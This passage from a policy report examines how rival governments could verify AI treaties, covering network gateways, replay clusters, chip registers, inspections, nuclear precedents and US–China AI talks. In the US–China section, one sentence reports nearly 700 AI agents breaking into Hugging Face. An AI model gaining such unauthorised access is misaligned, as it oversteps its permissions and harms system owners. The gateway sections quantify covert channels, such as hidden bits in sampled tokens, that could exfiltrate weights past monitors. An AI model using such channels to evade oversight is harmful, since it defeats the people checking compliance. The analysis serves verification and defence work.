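| The number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | Up to 19 bits per window | Fix the number for each connection |
| The order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Fix the order |
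| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Investigate unusual failure rates |

The figures for replies and failures are for 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity, with the Prover in control of all their output.

The largest gap in this monitoring is the model's replies. A language model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones. The Prover can disclose the random numbers so that the Verifier can repeat the choice, but GPUs round slightly differently depending on the order of the calculation, so the two results may not match. A Verifier that allows for these differences could miss about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At full capacity, that would be enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

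Exact replay would close this gap. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced the output of several types of NVIDIA GPU bit for bit, using software that imitates their rounding. The Verifier would not need identical hardware, but the Prover would have to record details such as how many requests the GPU processed together. The software is a proof of concept, and Cankaya has not optimised it for speed.

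A reader commenting on *A System Overview* objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent the results from matching, and that any update could introduce one. Cankaya replied that popular programs for running trained models already give repeatable results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this but maintained that training would be much harder to replay. That objection matters greatly for an agreement that limits training.

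Even the smallest channel could be useful to a state whose secret is short. An AI system might spend months looking for a flaw in a rival's software and need only two kilobytes to describe it. Faked hardware failures could transmit that description in about two weeks. The gateway also doesn't stop hidden messages from going in, so a Prover could disguise instructions for a secret job as ordinary customer requests.

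### What the design takes for granted

The gateway can record only what passes through it, so someone also has to make sure that the Prover doesn't carry a drive out of the building or send data by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring the perimeter, the cabling, everyone who enters and any suspicious radio or sound emissions. He thinks keeping such hidden channels below a few thousand bits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them.

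Training that spans several data centres would be difficult to monitor, because the machines would exchange huge amounts of data over links that are hard to guard. Cankaya expects future data centres to be large enough that training will not need to span several. The design also does not cover computing at undeclared sites, which the Verifier would have to look for by other means.

So far the gateway has existed only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 million bits per second, while the example cluster would send out about 8,000 times as much. The individual parts are more mature. Germany's stock exchange uses programmable taps to record trading traffic, and researchers have built an active warden from a reprogrammed network switch. But Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a warden with its logic fixed in circuits, and nobody had built one when he wrote *A System Overview*.

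There seems to be no published account of anyone building or attacking the complete gateway, so the absence of known attacks is not evidence that it is secure. If governments installed it, a state could also build a replica and practise on it in secret before attacking the real device.

### Rerunning the work

A hash shows that the Prover has kept the right data, but not that the declared model produced it. To check which model produced the data, the Verifier needs a trusted cluster where the two sides rerun a sample of the work.

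Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each. One customer's request produces 120 tokens and the next produces 70. The first hash then covers all of the first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the Verifier challenges that hash, the Prover has to supply both requests, both replies and the model. The cluster runs the model again, puts the tokens back into packets and checks that the hash matches.

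In the simplest arrangement, the Verifier secures the machines so that it can trust their output, and the Prover controls what leaves the room to protect its secrets. This can bring back the shared anchor, depending on why each side trusts the machines. Baker and colleagues propose analysing tapped data on "mutually secured chips", which is a shared anchor on a smaller scale. Cankaya and colleagues mention confidential computing as one option for the replay. If the two sides relied on its attestation reports, they would again be trusting whoever held the chipmaker's root key.

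*A System Overview* avoids this by using at least three small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. The clusters are inside the Prover's data centre and cut off from outside networks.

1. The Verifier sends in its challenge over a one-way link.
2. Splitters give every cluster the same data from the Prover.
3. Each cluster checks the hash and reruns the work independently.
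4. The clusters compare their answers. If they agree, a short result goes to both governments. If they don't, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

The clusters can use ordinary AI chips that nobody trusts. A small, simple computer gives the AI chips the inputs but withholds the output that the Prover has claimed. A compromised chip cannot fake a match because it has no access to the claimed output. Each government then needs to trust only its own small computer, which it can build in its own country.

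This arrangement does not require both sides to trust the same processor. They still have to share the splitters, one-way links and walls, but these contain no software, and inspectors can take samples to a laboratory. A fused-glass splitter is far easier to check than a chip with billions of transistors.

The Prover still takes a considerable risk, because its rival's computer would handle model weights and customers' data. Cankaya warns that a leak of just a few bits could matter. Even a deliberate error reveals one bit, because the Verifier sees that no result came out. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many errors to tolerate. But the clusters might fill only three racks, which are much easier to guard than an entire data centre.

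A cheating Prover could also abuse the rule that all the clusters must agree. If a replay were about to expose the cheating, the Prover could block the result by having its own cluster report a different answer. The Verifier would know that something was wrong but could not prove cheating, and the Prover could blame a technical fault. The third cluster would help settle the dispute if both sides accepted it as neutral. Cankaya acknowledges that the governments would need a procedure for telling faults from cheating, but does not specify the details.

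### Checking a warhead without measuring it

The trusted cluster reads secrets and must then keep them from leaking, like the information barriers that arms-control researchers have struggled to build. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston found a way to avoid recording the secret at all. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true, in this case that two warheads are the same, without revealing anything else.

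In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea with detectors in which neutrons create visible bubbles. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000 bubbles in each detector.

1. The host has a genuine warhead that both sides accept as a reference, perhaps one that the inspector picked from a deployed missile. At a certain spot, a warhead of this type lets through enough neutrons to make 400 bubbles.
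2. In private, the host preloads the detector for that spot with 600 bubbles. It does the same for the other spots, and prepares one set of detectors for each warhead.
3. The inspector randomly decides which set to use with which warhead.
4. They fire neutrons through the warheads. If a warhead matches the reference, every detector ends up with about 1,000 bubbles, the same as if there had been no warhead in the way. The inspector learns nothing about its design.

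A host could prepare a set of detectors to match a fake warhead, but the inspector might use that set on the genuine one. If there are one genuine warhead and nine identical fakes, each with a matching set, the genuine warhead has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the right set. If the test misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host goes undetected with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. Repeating the test lowers this probability. A mismatch could also reveal part of the warhead's design, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

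The 2016 experiment used blocks of steel and aluminium in place of warheads. When the objects matched, the bubble counts varied only as much as chance would predict. The test clearly detected three of four altered arrangements. The fourth, in which an aluminium block replaced a steel one, was borderline and would have needed more testing. The detectors contain no electronics for either side to tamper with. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a later design in which the inspector makes the detectors and the host may take apart a random selection, so each side can check equipment it didn't make.

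AI monitoring has no equally simple equivalent. Warheads of the same type should give matching results when scanned with a neutron beam, whereas a data centre's work changes every second. An approved model could serve as the reference, but a Verifier would still need to check the model's output for each new input.

Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs could let the Verifier check declared work without its machines seeing the data. *A System Overview* treats them as a possible replacement for the trusted clusters. It cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the Verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the declared work was false.

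The largest models would take much more computation to check. The proofs also can't yet reproduce the rounding of real GPUs exactly, so a Prover could still hide messages in its replies. Each proof covers only the job it describes, so the Verifier would still need something like the gateway to show that the Prover had declared everything that left the building.

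## Agreements that need no shared hardware anchor

The gateway and the clusters that rerun declared work would require rivals to trust little of the same hardware, but nobody has built the complete system. Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could choose rules they can check by visiting buildings, counting machines and measuring electricity. These checks work much better for some agreements than for others.

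| What the states agree to do | Evidence the Verifier needs | Can it check without trusted chip reports? | How precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of AI incidents | Very little when a warning arrives | Partly | It may never learn of an incident that the other side kept quiet |
| Declare or cap their chips | A count at known sites and a search for hidden ones | Yes at known sites, partly elsewhere | Almost exactly at known sites, but it could miss hidden clusters of 10,000 chips or more |
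| Keep chips switched off | Seals, cameras and power readings | Yes at known sites | Almost exactly |
| Limit large training runs | The number of operations and which chips worked together | Only by limiting the size of sites | It gets an upper limit that may be far above the true figure |
| Limit what a model may do | The model, and proof that it is the one in use | Hardly | It can test only the model it receives |

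Once inspectors have counted the chips in a building, they can estimate the most work those chips could do. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 8,000 H100s perform about 10^26 operations in a year, so a ban on larger sites would limit each site to roughly that many operations a year. But the ban would also outlaw larger data centres that only run finished models for customers, and governments would need another rule to stop several sites from sharing one job.

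Rules about a model's behaviour, such as a ban on helping users design weapons, are even harder to verify, because a Prover could give inspectors a compliant model to test and then run a different one.

### The MIRI draft treaty

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty that relies at first on inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. These limits are low enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

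1. Owners report their chips. Intelligence agencies and police look for any that owners have not reported.
2. Owners move every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips and try to establish whether they are running existing models or training new ones.
4. If inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, the owner switches them off, and inspectors continuously check that they stay off.
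5. Officials track new chips from the factory so that none go to unmonitored sites.

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. Someone who kept to the 16-chip limit could therefore break the rule on monitored runs fairly quickly, but not the outright ban.

The third step is the difficult one, because an inspector beside a running server can't see what it is computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime based on the MIRI draft that would combine cameras, power and network measurements, mechanisms on the chips, and reruns of declared work. Most of these would require the kind of devices that governments hoped to avoid by relying on inspectors, and would raise the same problems of trust. Only the fourth step, switching the chips off, clearly needs no such devices.

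MIRI's researchers also want governments to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms for the chips, which would allow more use of AI with fewer inspections. They acknowledge that under their treaty America would give up its lead in AI, industry would face costs, and secrets could leak to inspectors. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### Seals, cameras and the power supply

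Counting chips at a known site is fairly easy because inspectors can check a random sample. If a Prover had secretly removed the chips from 1 per cent of its servers, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one empty server. The Prover might fill the gaps with dummy cards, so inspectors would also want to see some of the chips complete a known calculation in the expected time.

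Inspectors can also check that chips are off much more easily than they can check what running chips are doing. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts at full load. While the site is running, even a small error in the inspectors' estimate of its power needs could hide the work of thousands of chips. If the site is supposed to be off, a reading of 1 megawatt would suggest that about 1,000 chips were running. Inspectors could disconnect the main supply, seal the switches and racks, and leave cameras to watch for generators or anyone carrying chips out.

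The Verifier can supply its own cameras and seals. A Prover would worry about a rival's camera in a working data centre, but a camera pointed at idle racks reveals little.

Seals and cameras can still fail. Roger Johnston's team, working at the Los Alamos and later Argonne national laboratories in the United States, defeated most of the seals it tested, often within minutes and with cheap tools. The host country can also remove the equipment. In June 2022, Iran took down 27 cameras belonging to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency knew at once, but it could no longer track how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran was making.

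Inspectors at a working site also threaten the Prover's secrets. Someone with continuing access to the chips might copy model weights, plant a listening device or recruit an employee. Escorts and covers over sensitive equipment would reduce this danger but make it easier to hide a violation. Switching everything off would protect the secrets, but leave very expensive chips idle.

### Finding chips that nobody has declared

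Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, divide verification into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that owners have hidden. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements, including MIRI's, and found that the proposals concentrate on the first job. Two contain no measures for finding hidden chips.

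Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two jobs are technically feasible today. In the worst case, governments could cut the power to a site they didn't trust or halt the production of chips they couldn't track. But they expect the search for hidden chips to become impossible as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. The table below gives their description of how a data centre looks from outside, and shows how long its chips would take to reach three possible limits on training if they ran at 40 per cent of peak speed.

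| H100s | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years | 80 years |
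| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 80 years | 800 years |

Satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody has tried to hide them. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but only of a building's exterior, and the Prover can close its airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state deliberately concealed them.

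Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. Two of the eight proposals would ban training only above 10^27 operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take eight years to reach that figure, which gives inspectors plenty of time to find it. The same cluster would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 in three days, and even a cluster of 1,000 would exceed it in a month. MIRI's limit therefore requires inspectors to find sites far smaller than satellites can reliably detect.

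Electricity records don't close this gap. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load could belong to an aluminium smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The records would also come from power companies under the Prover's control, and a secret site could generate its own electricity.

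Sales records may help more. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000 chips, or a thousand of 1,000. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch has located the buildings that hold just 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

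New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Inspectors at a small number of factories could record each chip before it shipped. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for such chips in the next few years.

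However, they assume that all these measures work as intended. They don't examine how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is the central problem between rivals. China wants to make its own AI chips, and an American Verifier would need inspectors in Chinese factories to count them. A ban on sales is a poor substitute for a register, because buyers in China have planned large projects around American chips that the US government had forbidden them to have.

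### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People can reveal things that a satellite can't see. Suppose each employee of a secret data centre has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it in any year. The chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent if the site employs 200 people, and about 10 per cent if it employs 20. The real odds would probably be worse for the Verifier, because a state would choose loyal employees and watch them closely.

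A defector can still expose what other methods have missed. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist, defected to Britain and revealed a vast Soviet biological weapons programme. The programme violated a treaty that had been in force since 1975 but had no system of inspections. Informants can also lie. An Iraqi known as Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States cited his claims in 2003 to justify invading the country.

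Inspectors can request interviews as well as wait for volunteers. The MIRI draft depends heavily on interviews and whistleblowers because it would restrict research on better training methods, which a few people can do with very little hardware. But a scientist whose family lives under the government being inspected may not feel free to answer. Before the 2003 invasion, many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to inspectors unless an official was present or the conversation was recorded.

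Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into networks and recruit spies without the Prover's permission. Their findings may convince their own government but be hard to use in public. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by treaty but did not publicly identify the missile until 2017, partly to protect its sources. Russia denied the violation throughout, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. In an AI agreement, a government might similarly have to choose between tolerating a violation and revealing how it knew.

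These methods are most useful in combination. If four methods each had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden site in a given year, together they would have a 76 per cent chance. In practice, a state that builds underground, generates its own power and employs soldiers would make several methods fail at once.

### What nuclear inspectors could count

The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons for decades without a shared root of trust. In 1972 they agreed to cap launchers for long-range missiles, which each side could count with its own satellites. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. A 1987 treaty added on-site inspections, and for 13 years American inspectors worked at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. Under New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, the United States and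 Russia gave their missiles identification numbers, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. The host covered the warheads during inspections so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

Negotiators made these treaties verifiable mainly by limiting large objects that take years to build. They have never put into practice a system for confirming that an object is a real warhead, a task that caused problems for the information barriers. Missiles correspond roughly to data centres and chips, which inspectors can count, but a training run has no good nuclear counterpart.

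Nuclear material comes closer, but it is easier to inspect than computing. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is. An H100, however, looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering a customer's question, and its owner can switch between the two in minutes. Enrichment also leaves evidence. In 2003, IAEA inspectors found traces of enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop even though Iran had renovated it first. Once a chip's memory is cleared, it holds no similar trace of the model it trained.

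It is also harder with AI to verify that a state has got rid of a forbidden product. In 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors could weigh what was left. If a state handed over or deleted a forbidden model, nobody could be sure that it hadn't kept a copy on a hard drive.

Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit on computing, because the amount needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. By contrast, the IAEA has for decades treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that developers are learning to train models over slow connections between ordinary machines, which would make small, scattered clusters more useful.

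Chips have one advantage, which is that their supply chain is more concentrated than uranium mining. But the IAEA's experience in Iraq supports Koopmanschap and Barten's concern about hidden capacity. In the 1980s the agency regularly inspected the material Iraq had declared at its main nuclear centre. Iraq was also running a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the same centre, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on a stronger inspection protocol, which gave the agency wider access in countries that accepted it.

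### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have so far aimed for the first kind of agreement, in which they warn each other of incidents. Their early talks went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as "a trap". The two governments nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

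The United States and China held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led it (udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Neither quoted passage mentions verification.

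The governments have not publicly said what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. This has already happened within the United States, where nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

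Even a hotline raises a verification problem. If American agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington might want to tell Beijing that it was an accident. But the researcher Christopher LaRoche argues in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. A record of the agents' instructions would help only if Beijing had reason to think it was genuine.

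*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, an account with links to China's state broadcaster, lists three subjects for the next round of talks: a common scale for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI in wider diplomacy. The rules it proposes would cover what happens when a government fails to report an incident, but not how the other government would find out. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could help each country test its own models, but they don't give either access to the other's.

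Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely hard, since a rival would have to know how commanders reached a decision in wartime.

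The governments set the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether the session took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published three days before that date, proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December.

A treaty with inspections still looks remote. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

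### Whether coarse rules can last

Some people conclude that governments should start with what they can check now, and arms control offers some support for this. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory for decades, and the 1972 agreement relied on satellites alone, but 15 years later it accepted American inspectors at a missile factory. By then, the two sides had practiced exchanging data and settling complaints under rules that were easy to check.

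The same history also supports the opposite conclusion, that coarse rules won't last without better technology. The 1972 agreement limited launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't determine. Both countries then fitted more warheads to their missiles, so their arsenals grew under the cap. A cap on chips would similarly encourage developers to get more out of each chip. AI is also changing too quickly for governments to spend 15 years building up to proper inspections.

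More precise rules of this kind would quickly become intrusive. Inspectors who could not tell training from ordinary use would have to live at the site, limit its size or switch it off. A government might accept this for a few weeks after a serious accident, but hospitals and companies that depended on the machines would soon object. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that better monitoring would let permitted work continue and so make an agreement easier to adopt.

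The case against coarse rules is strong when an agreement bans training above 10^24 operations but lets large data centres keep serving customers. Such an agreement needs detailed evidence of what the chips are doing, although that evidence could come from network gateways and rerunning computations instead of a shared root of trust. The case is weaker for agreements on incident notices, a register of chips, or a very high limit that only the largest clusters could break.

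A register is the most urgent of these because it gets harder to create with time. If inspectors recorded every new chip, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began. Until recording starts, every chip that leaves a factory adds to the number they may later have to find.
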